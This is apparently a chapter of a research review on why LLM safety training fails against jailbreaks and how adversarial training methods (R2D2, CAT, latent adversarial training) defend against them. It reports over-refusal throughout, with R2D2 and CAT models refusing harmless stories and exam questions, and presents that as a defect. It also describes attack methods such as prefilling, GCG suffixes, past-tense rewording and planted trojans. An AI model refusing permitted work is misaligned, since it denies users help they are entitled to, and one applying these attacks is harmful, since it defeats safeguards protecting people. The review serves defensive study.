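Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, offered a more specific explanation that they could measure on open models. They argued that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of the reply. The probability of a harmful answer *h* to a request *x* is

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(rest of h | x, h₁),

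where h₁ is the answer's first token. Suppose safety training cuts the first factor from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9. The probability of the harmful answer falls from 45% to 0.09%, and the model looks very safe in ordinary tests. But if anything makes the model start with h₁, the probability of the rest is still 90%.

Qi and colleagues tested whether real models behave this way by comparing the next-token predictions of chat models and their base models, which had no safety training, on harmful answers to 330 requests. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that.

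They also found that a base model can seem safe if its reply starts with a refusal. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. When they supplied the first few words of a refusal for the model to continue, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. A model can therefore do well on a safety test by learning only to start its replies with a refusal. Llama 2 Chat began 96.1% of its replies to these requests with one of two stock phrases.

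They then tried the reverse, supplying the opening of a harmful answer, which is called prefilling. Llama 2 Chat produced harmful replies 42.1% of the time after five prefilled tokens and 57.0% after 40. Prefilling requires control over the model's output, which anyone running an open-weight model has. GCG exploits the same weakness through the input, by searching for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin by agreeing.

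#### Why training stops at the opening

Qi and colleagues blame the training examples. People don't naturally write a reply that starts to give harmful instructions and then refuses, so supervised fine-tuning rarely includes one. In reinforcement learning, the model soon stops producing harmful openings, so the later parts of its replies contain no harmful text to penalise.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason. Once a refusal has begun, even a base model can predict much of the rest. If the model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's score has size 1 − *p*. That size is 0.99 for a surprising first token with *p* = 0.01, but 0.1 for a predictable later token with *p* = 0.9. Training therefore changes how the model begins a response much more than how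 it continues.

The theorem assumes that later tokens become almost certain. In measurements on two Llama base models, the probability of the exact next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5. The effect is therefore milder in real models than in the theorem.

#### Training the model to recover

Qi and colleagues tested their explanation by trying to correct the fault. They collected 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on them. Half the time, they gave the model between one and 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained it to continue with the refusal. They mixed in ordinary instructions, paired with the model's earlier answers, to preserve its usefulness. The table shows attack success rates before and after this training.

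| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Changing the settings for random sampling | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| GCG, same set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, requests from the original GCG paper | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The fix cost little usefulness. In comparisons with an older OpenAI model on ordinary instructions, the model's win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

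The results suggest that shallow refusal is a cause of GCG's success but not the only one. Prefilling almost stopped working, while GCG still succeeded nearly one time in five. A good suffix may do more than produce an agreeing first phrase, for example by making the model treat the request as harmless.

The protection also weakened later in the reply. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to recover in this way. After a harmful opening of 500 tokens, the training raised the refusal rate from at most 1.3% to between 47% and 61%, depending on the set of requests, but the model still continued about half the harmful replies.

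Lyu and colleagues also found that inserting a short harmful passage into the middle of a refusal could make the model switch to giving a harmful answer, even after many tokens of refusing. A deeper refusal is therefore not enough, because the model has to be able to return to refusing from any point in the reply.

Training can avoid shallow refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that introducing safety examples in stages suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did between positions 20 and 100. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that learns to assess a request before answering it. In this model, safety training affects the whole assessment rather than mainly the first few tokens. But the GCG results from Qi and colleagues show that deeper safety training does not by itself stop an optimised attack.

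### How safety training separates safe from unsafe inputs

Shallow refusal explains what happens after the reply starts, but the model must first treat the request as one to refuse. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied how models do this in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*. They are a different team from the one that mixed human attacks into LLaMA's training.

They built an artificial language in which each input combines a task with a subject. Neither part is unsafe alone, but the combination can be. Designing a bicycle and describing the history of bombs are both harmless, but designing a bomb is not. They trained small language models on this language, then used safety training to make the models output a blank token for unsafe combinations. Because they controlled the language, they could build attacks that matched Wei and colleagues' two causes. They also ran an optimised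 attack that adjusts embeddings directly.

Each layer of a model processes an input by calculating a set of numbers called activations. Jain and colleagues measured how far each input's activations were from the average for safe inputs and from the average for unsafe ones. After safety training, the inputs formed two clusters, which were further apart in deeper layers and after stronger kinds of safety training. They found similar clusters in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using 500 safe and unsafe instructions in English.

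A small change in the weights produced the clusters. If W is a layer's weights before safety training, ΔW is the change and *a* is the activation entering the layer, the layer now calculates

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + ΔWa.

ΔWa was large for unsafe inputs but close to zero for safe ones. In effect, safety training had added a detector for unsafe inputs to a model that otherwise worked much as before.

As a simplified example of how an attack can get past such a detector, suppose ΔW responds to only one direction in the activations. A plain harmful request scores 0.8 in that direction and a harmless request scores 0.02. If an attacker rewords the harmful request so that it also scores 0.02, ΔW has almost no effect, and the layer treats the request nearly as it would have before safety training. The attacker has to change only that score, and the rest of the activation can still carry the request's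 meaning.

Successful attacks in the artificial language produced activations close to those of safe inputs, and ΔW hardly affected them. The more often a type of attack succeeded, the closer its activations were to the safe cluster. This held for both the attacks modelled on human jailbreaks and the optimised embeddings, so the two may get past safety training in a similar way.

Jain and colleagues also tested whether ΔW was responsible by changing it directly. When they made ΔW larger than training had, the model with the weakest safety training resisted jailbreaks better and still performed well on safe inputs. This is stronger evidence than the clusters alone, which might have been only a side effect of refusal.

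This explanation has two main limits. The detailed analysis of attacks used the artificial language, where inputs are much simpler than real conversations. It also included only successful attacks, which by definition make the model respond as it would to a safe input, so some similarity inside the model is unsurprising. The study describes how the detector fails but does not explain why training left those particular inputs undetected.

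In real chat models, the information needed to refuse may exist without affecting the reply. Zhang and colleagues took harmful and harmless answers from existing datasets and gave models the first part of each, followed by the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. A simple classifier could tell the two kinds of answer apart with more than 99.5% accuracy from the activations at that marker. They were much harder to separate at the start of the reply, before the models had seen any of the answer. A jailbreak can exploit this early uncertainty, and once the answer is under way, the model tends to continue even though the harm can be detected from its activations.

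*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning mainly makes existing refusals more likely and so probably won't protect against unfamiliar attacks. This is an inference from research on reasoning, where reinforcement learning seems to adjust how models use abilities they already have. The paper doesn't specify how different an attack must be to count as unfamiliar.

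### Ordinary rephrasings and changes of tense

Sometimes a plain rephrasing is enough to get past refusal training. Addepalli and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (2024). They had GPT-4o write about 1,000 paraphrases of each of 100 harmful requests. They also had a model without safety training answer each request, then asked GPT-4o for questions that would lead to those answers. In both methods, they neither told GPT-4o to write jailbreaks nor used the target model's replies to improve the questions.

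The table shows the results when GPT-4o was also the target. The middle columns give the share of the 100 original requests for which at least 1, 10 or 100 of the new questions succeeded.

| New questions | At least 1 in 1,000 | At least 10 | At least 100 | Average success per question |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Paraphrases | 67% | 38% | 6% | 2.2% |
| Questions based on answers | 89% | 68% | 8% | 3.6% |

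GPT-4o refused all 100 original requests when asked once. Repeating each request 100 times, with some randomness in the replies, produced a harmful answer for only three. The model also refused almost 98% of the paraphrases. Testing one random paraphrase per request would have made the model look fairly safe, but someone who tried them all would have succeeded on two-thirds of the requests.

These figures may overstate the failure. The judge was given the new question and its answer, so it could count an unsafe answer as a success even if the question had drifted from the original request. In tests on GPT-3.5, questions closer in meaning to the original had lower success rates.

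Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, tried the even simpler change of turning harmful requests into questions about the past. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write up to 20 versions of each of 100 requests, and counted a request as a success if any version worked. They repeated the test with the future tense. The table gives the results for five of the models, all from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4 judged the replies except in the column marked Llama 3.

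| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Past tense, Llama 3 judge | Future tense |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% | 94% |

The judges disagreed by as much as 42 percentage points, so the exact rates are uncertain. A question about the past may also get a historical answer that is less useful to an attacker. OpenAI's o1 models, which reason before they reply, still failed to refuse most of the requests but often gave less specific information.

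Repeated attempts explain only part of the result, since a single past-tense version already worked on 57% of the requests to GPT-4o. A known set of GCG suffixes, optimised on Vicuna, worked on only 1% of requests to GPT-4o, according to the Llama 3 judge. R2D2, which was adversarially trained against GCG, also failed on nearly every past-tense request.

Once researchers knew about the gap, they could easily close it with past-tense training examples, but the model then refused more harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on another 50. When these examples made up 2% of the training data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24%, and the share of borderline harmless requests the model refused rose from 3% to 6%. At 5%, the attack stopped working, but the model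 refused 22% of the borderline requests. At 30%, it refused 61% of them.

Refusal training fails partly because of ordinary poor generalisation. The safety data missed a common way of asking, and finding that gap did not require an optimiser. Optimisers make the problem worse because they can find failures that people would be unlikely to reach by rephrasing. Addepalli and colleagues provide some evidence that the two kinds of failure differ. When a defence replaced words in the prompt with synonyms, GCG's success rate on GPT-3.5 fell from 47% to 15%, while the rate for natural questions based on answers fell only from 95% to 84%. The GCG suffixes depended on exact wording, whereas the natural questions worked because of wider gaps in the training data, which more varied data might fill.

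### The case for broader data

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) makes the best case for this approach. The researchers thought existing safety data contained too few kinds of attack, so they used GPT-4 to identify the tactics in about 17,000 prompts from real chatbot users. They found 105,438 uses of tactics and grouped them into 5,688 kinds. They drew on these tactics to build WildJailbreak, the dataset later used to train Olmo 3.

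This approach assumes that new attacks often recombine familiar tactics. The 5,688 tactics form more than 16 million possible pairs, and many WildJailbreak prompts combine more than two tactics. No dataset can include every combination, so the approach works only if a model trained on some combinations learns to recognise others.

The team fine-tuned the Llama 2 7B base model on 300,000 general examples, with or without 200,000 more from WildJailbreak. The added examples were split equally among plain harmful requests, disguised harmful requests, and harmless versions of each. The table compares the results with two alternatives. The "DAN" column covers templates that people had written and shared, and the next column covers new attacks made the same way as those in WildJailbreak.

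| Training data | Plain harmful requests | DAN templates | New WildJailbreak attacks | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| General data, refusals removed | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| General data with its original refusals | 20.8% | 49.7% | 60.4% | 1.6% |
| Refusals removed, earlier public safety data added | 66.0% | 27.3% | 67.7% | 0.4% |
| Refusals removed, WildJailbreak added | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

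The first three columns of figures are attack success rates. WildJailbreak training lowered all three without making the model refuse many harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. It protected against DAN templates better than the earlier safety data did, although that data included examples from the DAN collection. The model's general abilities barely changed.

The mix of training examples mattered as well as the number. The new WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 57.5% of the time against a model trained only on plain requests, both harmful and harmless. Training only on disguised harmful requests reduced this to 1.0%, but the model then refused 54.8% of the harmless requests that resembled them. In a separate experiment, adding 2,000 WildJailbreak examples made the model noticeably safer, but getting satisfactory responses more than 95% of the time took up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000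 general examples.

These results show that machine-written training data based on human tactics can generalise much better than the past-tense failures might suggest. But the 1.7% success rate comes from attacks built with the same tactics and method as the training data. The DAN templates, which came from elsewhere and are a better test of unfamiliar attacks, succeeded eight times as often.

The main experiments in *WildTeaming at Scale* also used fixed lists of prompts, so no attacker studied the trained model or ran a search against it. The results are therefore evidence that training on broad data helps defend against reused and recombined human attacks, but they provide little evidence about optimised attacks.

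*Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) reports a search against a model with extra safety training. The model was Llama 3 8B Instruct, fine-tuned on general instructions and 2,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, following a recipe that an earlier team had found effective. The GCG search still succeeded 56% of the time, and a stronger version succeeded 68% of the time. Both figures count any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so they probably overstate how often the answers were useful. The safety data was much smaller than WildJailbreak and lacked its range of attack tactics, so a model trained on broader data might have resisted the same searches better.

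## 2023 to 2025: Putting the attacker inside language-model training

Robust optimisation had given image classifiers partial protection by searching for new attacks at every update. In 2023 Jain and colleagues could not do the same with a language model because GCG was too slow, so they trained on human-written attacks instead. Five months later, *HarmBench* introduced R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), a training method that runs GCG against the model as it learns. Its designers faced several problems that image researchers had not.

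### How attacks on text differ from attacks on images

PGD training limits how far the attacker may change each picture, but jailbreaks have no such natural limit. Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that a model should never produce certain harmful text, whatever the prompt, so the attacker may use any prompt.

People rarely inspect prompts before a model reads them, so an attacker gains little by making an attack inconspicuous. Jain and colleagues point out that the only fixed limit on an attack is the amount of text the model can take in, which is too large to constrain the attacker. They propose limiting the attacker's computation instead, measured by how many times the attacker runs the model. By this standard, a defence that makes attacks take a hundred times more computation is useful even if it can't stop them all. They also regard robustness to white-box attackers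 as an aspiration, since anyone who has the weights can remove the safety training by fine-tuning the model.

The training examples differ too. A developer can attack every picture in an image dataset and keep its original label as the correct answer. With a language model, it is unclear what an attack on a harmless request would be, because the model should answer the request with or without a strange suffix. According to *HarmBench*, training on attacked images makes a network's output change less when a picture is altered slightly, while training on jailbreaks restricts what the model will write.

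It is also harder to tell whether an attack on a language model has succeeded. An attack on an image classifier works if the classifier gives the wrong label, but "harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers usually ask another language model to judge the reply. Rando and colleagues warn that these judges make mistakes and that attackers can fool them. A defence can also score well just because it includes a filter similar to the judge. The filter blocks the replies that the judge would count as harmful, and the judge overlooks the same harmful replies that the filter lets through.

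A harmful reply shouldn't count as a successful attack if the user supplied the harmful text and only asked the model to repeat it, because the user learns nothing new. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training an attacking model and a defending model against each other. The training discards attacks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for a superficial change, such as a translation. Without this rule, the attacking model could earn rewards for useless attacks.

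Finally, text is harder to search than images because tokens are discrete. Jain and colleagues showed how much this weakens the attacker by testing a filter that blocks text to which a language model assigns very low probability. The filter caught almost every GCG suffix. They then changed the search to favour more probable suffixes, but it could not make suffixes both probable and effective. As they gave more weight to evading the filter, the attack became less effective than asking the harmful question directly. They would have expected an image attack to achieve both aims quickly.

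The filter also flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts, too many for a product to reject. Still, the experiment shows why results from images may not apply to text. Weak search methods hinder attackers, but they also leave developers without strong attacks for training and testing.

Rando and colleagues conclude that security problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate with language models, while even small changes to images remain an unsolved problem. They argue that it is difficult to specify which outputs to forbid, because an attacker can split a harmful task into questions that each look harmless. This is their reply to the view that jailbreaks might be easier to prevent than attacks on image classifiers, since a language model only has to avoid certain outputs while a classifier must label every picture correctly.

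Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to break with typical attacks, but argue that worst-case robustness has barely improved. They recommend that researchers who want to understand the problem scientifically study narrow versions of it with precise rules. R2D2 is close to this approach because it trains against one well-defined attack, a GCG suffix.

### The cost of a fresh attack

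GCG usually runs for 500 steps, which takes 256,000 model evaluations per prompt, whereas strong adversarial training on images uses fewer than ten gradient steps per update. Jain and colleagues estimated that GCG needed 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on image classifiers.

According to *HarmBench*, an A100, a leading AI chip of the time, needed 20 minutes to produce one GCG attack on a model with 7 billion weights. At that speed, making one suffix for each of the 82,728 disguised harmful requests in WildJailbreak would take

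82,728 × 20 minutes ≈ 27,600 hours,

or about three years on a single chip. Robust optimisation would then require new attacks every time the weights changed.

### How R2D2 trains a model

R2D2's designers borrowed an idea from free adversarial training, which saves computing by carrying attacks over from one update to the next. R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attacks throughout training. Each entry contains a prompt and the agreeing phrase that GCG tries to make the model write. An update has four stages:

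1. The program draws eight attacks at random from the pool.
2. It runs five GCG steps on each attack, using the current model, and keeps the improved versions.
3. It calculates two losses on the attacked prompts and a third on ordinary instructions.
4. It adjusts the model's weights to reduce the sum of the three losses.

After every 50 updates, the program resets a fifth of the pool (36 attacks), which restarts the search from new places and keeps the attacks varied. Training ends after 500 updates.

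Let *x* be an attacked prompt, *t* the agreeing phrase and *r* a fixed refusal. The two losses on the attacks are

away loss = −log(1 − p(t | x))

toward loss = −log p(r | x).

The away loss is high when the attack is working. If the model gives the agreeing phrase a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 2.3, and if the probability falls to 0.01, the loss falls to about 0.01. Making that phrase unlikely doesn't determine what the model writes instead, so the toward loss trains it to write the refusal. The third loss is the usual one for supervised fine-tuning, calculated on UltraChat, a large set of conversations. It trains the model to keep answering ordinary requests.

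The away loss stops pushing once the phrase is rare. If the phrase were a single token with probability *p*, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's score would have size *p*, which shrinks towards zero as training succeeds. Jain and colleagues had instead trained their models away from harmful answers by lowering log *p* directly. The gradient of log *p* has size 1 − *p*, which grows towards 1 as the answer becomes rarer, so the training pushes hardest when there is little left to gain. This may be one reason their models ended up repeating a single token.

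In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, however, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) tried R2D2's form of the away loss in their own training method and could not find a model that was both robust and useful. They got better results by lowering log *p* with a cut-off.

The away loss also gives R2D2 the same "min-max" structure as PGD training. The away loss rises whenever the agreeing phrase becomes more likely, so the attacker's best suffix also produces the highest away loss. The toward loss fits this structure less well, because the suffix that makes agreement most likely may not be the one that makes refusal least likely. Xhonneux and colleagues suggest running a separate search for each loss, but this would require more computation.

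### How much computing the stored pool saved

Over a full training run, R2D2 performs

500 updates × 8 attacks × 5 steps = 20,000 GCG steps.

If it instead optimised every attack from scratch for the usual 500 steps, it would need

500 updates × 8 attacks × 500 steps = 2,000,000 steps.

The stored pool therefore reduces the number of attack steps by a factor of 100. The run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 A100-hours. Fresh attacks alone would have taken 4,000 × 20 minutes, or about 1,333 A100-hours.

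The time saving is only about tenfold because the 128 hours cover the whole run. At 20 minutes per 500 steps, GCG takes 2.4 seconds per step, so 20,000 steps should take about 13 hours. The remaining time presumably went on ordinary training and the overhead of combining it with a search.

Estimates of the compute R2D2 needs also depend on the settings. With 513 evaluations per step (the 512 candidates and one extra), 20,000 steps need about 10 million evaluations. Xhonneux and colleagues estimated about 166 million passes through the model because they used the settings in the released code, which specify 2,000 updates with 32 attacks each.

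This saving makes the attacks weaker. The program draws each place in the pool about 22 times during training, so even an attack that is never reset receives only about 111 GCG steps on average, compared with 500 in a full attack. However, each search starts from a string that worked fairly well on a slightly earlier version of the model. Free adversarial training had shown that slightly outdated attacks could be good enough for images. The test for R2D2 was whether the finished model could withstand full-strength GCG.

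### Results against GCG

*HarmBench* (Mazeika et al.) applied R2D2 to the base version of Mistral 7B, an open model, and compared the resulting model with Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base without any training to avoid harmful answers. The table gives attack success rates on all 400 requests and adds Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta trained on human-written attacks.

The last three attacks use a second language model to write prompts in ordinary sentences. The few-shot attack gives the second model earlier prompts that scored well and has it write more. PAIR repeatedly revises a prompt in response to the target's replies, and TAP does the same while exploring several revisions at once.

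| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain request | 65.8% | 14.2% | 0.8% |
| Human-written templates | 66.0% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| GCG, new suffix for each request | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| GCG, shared suffix | 61.1% | 0.0% | 19.7% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| Few-shot | 62.0% | 43.5% | 4.3% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |

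R2D2 was far more robust to GCG than any other model in the comparison. *HarmBench* gives headline GCG success rates of 5.9% against R2D2 and 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, which differ slightly from those in its full tables. Even at full strength, GCG could not reach a low loss on R2D2, and none of the seven token searches in the comparison succeeded against it more than 5.5% of the time. R2D2 did not have the problem seen in image classifiers trained with FGSM, which failed completely under a stronger search of the same kind.

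The R2D2 results are suspicious because adding an optimised suffix made an attack less likely to work than the plain request, which succeeded 14.2% of the time. The gap was larger for requests that came with background material, where plain requests succeeded 48% of the time and GCG 21%. Similarly, the FGSM-trained image classifier was more accurate on attacked pictures than on clean ones. R2D2 may have learned to refuse requests with garbled suffixes. If so, GCG's low success rate partly reflects R2D2's ability to recognise suffixes, and is weaker evidence of its ability to recognise harmful requests.

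### Comparing R2D2 with plain refusal training

Zephyr had no safety training, so any refusal training would have helped to some extent, and comparing R2D2 with Zephyr can't show how much of the gain came from the GCG search. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) made a better comparison. They fine-tuned the chat models Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on the same data with either R2D2 or plain refusal training. The data contained 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless ones and 150 harmless requests that looked risky.

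The table shows attack success rates on 400 harmful requests, averaged over three judging models. The last column shows how many of a separate set of 100 harmless but risky-looking requests each model answered.

| Model and training | Plain request | GCG | PAIR | Human-written templates | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral 7B, original | 41.1% | 63.5% | 69.7% | 72.9% | 92.4% |
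| Mistral 7B, refusal training | 13.5% | 57.5% | 43.4% | 15.3% | 88.4% |
| Mistral 7B, R2D2 | 5.6% | 22.7% | 39.5% | 19.2% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 10.4% | 27.1% | 29.9% | 7.1% | 97.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, refusal training | 4.9% | 28.3% | 29.1% | 7.2% | 96.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, R2D2 | 4.8% | 22.5% | 19.4% | 6.3% | 90.2% |

The Mistral results are some of the clearest evidence that refusal training needs to include a search for attacks. Plain refusal training cut the success rate of human-written templates from 72.9% to 15.3%, but cut GCG's only from 63.5% to 57.5%. R2D2 cut GCG's rate to 22.7% and did slightly worse than plain refusal training against the templates. Both methods used the same requests, so the amount of harmful material in the training data does not explain the difference.

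R2D2 helped much less on Llama 3, where GCG's success rate was 22.5% after R2D2 and 28.3% after plain refusal training. Llama 3 had started out more robust, which left less room for improvement, but it was still vulnerable to GCG after R2D2.

R2D2 might do better with more careful tuning. Yu and colleagues, who were comparing it with their own method, kept its published settings after small trials showed that changing them often made the model much worse. They also could not get R2D2 to work on a third model, Gemma 7B, because training ran out of memory and became unstable.

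### The cost in refused requests

*HarmBench* reports that R2D2 preserved most of the model's usefulness. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability marked out of ten, the model scored 6.0, compared with 6.5 for Mistral's own chat version of the same base model. Xhonneux and colleagues found a larger gap between R2D2, which scored 5.74, and Zephyr, which scored 7.28. Zephyr had an extra round of preference training that R2D2 lacked, which may explain some of this gap.

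MT-Bench also failed to detect a serious fault in R2D2, its tendency to refuse harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 such requests, such as asking for a story or an explanation of how to bake a chocolate cake. Zephyr answered all of them, but R2D2 answered only 17 (42.5%). They also gave both models 5,700 questions in chat format from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. R2D2 refused 308 of the questions and Zephyr refused none.

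They traced the problem to the wording of the training data. Most of the harmful requests were blunt commands, and R2D2 had learned to refuse commands of that form. It refused to tell a story when given a short command, but complied when the same request was phrased as a polite question. The 40 test requests were also commands, so they revealed the fault, which MT-Bench's more varied prompts did not.

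The usual way of running MMLU hides the fault for a different reason. It leaves out the formatting that marks a message as part of a chat, and R2D2 had learned to refuse mainly when that formatting was present. Researchers who test safety with the chat format and usefulness without it can therefore conclude that a model is both safe and useful, even if it is never both in the same format. A real user's messages always arrive in the same format, whether or not they are harmful.

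The versions of R2D2 trained by Yu and colleagues refused far fewer harmless requests than the original R2D2 model. Of the 5,700 MMLU questions, the Mistral version refused 10 and the Llama 3 version refused 14. Both versions started from finished chat models, and their training data included harmless requests that looked risky, paired with helpful answers. The original model's extreme over-refusal was therefore probably not an unavoidable result of training against GCG. However, both versions still answered fewer risky-looking harmless requests than the models with plain refusal training did.

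### Attacks that R2D2 did not train on

R2D2 gave much less protection against attacks that did not resemble GCG. PAIR's success rate fell from 58.8% on Zephyr to 48.0% on R2D2, and TAP's fell from 66.5% to 60.8%. Llama 2 7B Chat was more vulnerable to GCG, which succeeded 32.5% of the time, than to PAIR and TAP, which each succeeded 9.3% of the time. The two models differ in many ways besides their safety training, but each did best against attacks similar to those in its training.

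As with image classifiers, searching for attacks during training gave language models protection that a fixed set of harmful requests had not, but mostly against the kinds of attack the search covered. GCG changes only the suffix, whereas PAIR and TAP rewrite the request itself. A model trained against GCG could therefore remain vulnerable to the other two, just as a classifier trained on small pixel changes had been vulnerable to rotated pictures.

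Gradient masking might also have contributed, since PAIR and TAP use no gradients and did far better than GCG against R2D2. This evidence is weaker than it would be for images, because PAIR and TAP also search through different kinds of prompt than GCG does. A fairer test would compare suffix searches with and without gradients.

*HarmBench* suggests that developers may need to train on several kinds of attack, and its own results support this. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024), by another team, reports a more extreme example, in which an attack designed for R2D2 succeeded on every request tested. The attack used prompts with a different structure from those in R2D2's training.

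Training against more kinds of attack takes more computation, since each kind needs its own search. Yu and colleagues calculated that R2D2 already needed 2,566 forward passes for every one in plain refusal training. A developer could instead train a single attacking model to write many kinds of prompt. The attacking model in *GPT-Red* does this by steering whole conversations towards a harmful request, sometimes over several turns, so its search is not limited to a suffix.

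## 2024 to 2026: Adversarial training on embeddings and activations

R2D2 used most of its compute to search for tokens. The model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that can change by any amount. From 2024, researchers had the training-time attack change these numbers directly, or change the activations that later layers compute from them. PGD then works much as it does on pixels, and an attack takes about ten steps instead of hundreds.

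A user who types text into a chat window can't change a model's internal vectors directly. Defenders train against such changes because they hope that a model which withstands them will also withstand harmful prompts made of real tokens. Every prompt is a sequence of vectors, so an attacker who could choose any vectors could reproduce every prompt. In practice, training limits how far each vector can move, and the limit may exclude the prompts attackers would use.

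### Continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux and colleagues, whose tests exposed R2D2's over-refusal, developed a method called continuous adversarial training, or CAT. If eᵢ is the embedding of the *i*th token in a harmful request, the attacker replaces it with

eᵢ + δᵢ, where ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε.

Each token gets its own change, and the number of tokens stays the same. For the models with 7 billion weights, ε was between 5% and 7.5% of the average length of an embedding. The attack takes ten gradient steps, each of which makes a chosen harmful answer *h* more likely. Training then lowers

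−0.5 log p(r | attacked request) + 0.5 log p(h | attacked request) − log p(a | ordinary request),

where *r* is a fixed refusal and *a* is a good answer to an ordinary request. These are the "toward", "away" and usefulness losses from R2D2, with a different form of the away loss. The first two have cut-offs, because models that pushed them too far stopped answering harmless requests.

One CAT attack takes 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for one R2D2 attack update. Xhonneux and colleagues put CAT's total at 234,000 passes, about 700 times fewer than their estimate for R2D2. The ratio is about 44 for the smaller R2D2 run described in *HarmBench*. *MixAT* (2025), which describes a later method, estimates that training a 7-billion-weight model cost $20 with CAT and $192 with R2D2, a ratio of about 10.

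The table shows five models before and after CAT. The first two columns of figures are attack success rates on 40 harmful requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. MT-Bench scores are out of ten.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | MT-Bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2B | 70.0% → 5.0% | 27.5% → 15.0% | 5.8 → 4.6 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 25.0% → 5.0% | 40.0% → 40.0% | 8.1 → 7.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 90.0% → 77.5% | 6.7 → 5.8 |
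| Zephyr 7B | 75.0% → 5.0% | 87.5% → 10.0% | 7.3 → 5.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5% → 5.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 6.3 → 6.0 |

None of these models was trained on GCG suffixes, yet GCG's success rate fell sharply on all five. Protection against changes to embeddings therefore carries over to some attacks made of real tokens. It carried over less reliably to PAIR, which rewrites the whole request.

Every model also became less useful. Phi-3 Mini answered 65% of 40 harmless commands, down from 97.5%. The Zephyr model refused 217 of 5,700 exam questions, not far below R2D2's 308.

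How often the model refused harmless commands depended partly on the loss function. Xhonneux and colleagues also trained Phi-3 Mini with a preference loss that keeps the model close to its original answers. That version resisted GCG and PAIR on all 40 requests and answered 90% of the harmless commands.

Training Gemma with the preference loss but no attacks lowered GCG's success rate by only 2.5 points, compared with 52.5 points when training included the attacks, so fine-tuning alone could explain little of the gain. Training with a one-step attack lowered it by 62.5 points. That result is encouraging, but GCG was the only attack in this test, and image classifiers trained on FGSM, also a one-step attack, had looked robust until somebody tested them with a stronger search of the same kind.

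Gradient masking does not seem to explain the main results. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit on the embedding attack, the attack broke every model they had trained. This is expected if the gradients still point towards harmful inputs.

### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training, or LAT, moves the attack deeper into the model. Suppose *f* stands for the model's early layers and *g* for the rest. An attack on the input produces g(f(x + δ)), while a latent attack produces

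g(f(x) + δ).

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) proposed adversarial training on activations as a defence against failures that developers have not found. Deeper layers represent an input in terms of more abstract concepts, so a small change there might trigger a harmful behaviour even if nobody knows which input would do so. The training-time attacker can produce some activations that no real input can, which makes it more powerful than any user.

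They tested the idea with trojans, which are behaviours planted in a model through its training data that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. They planted eight trojans in each model, then trained it further on clean data that contained none of the triggers. During this second stage, they either attacked the inputs or embeddings, attacked the activations, or added random noise to the activations.

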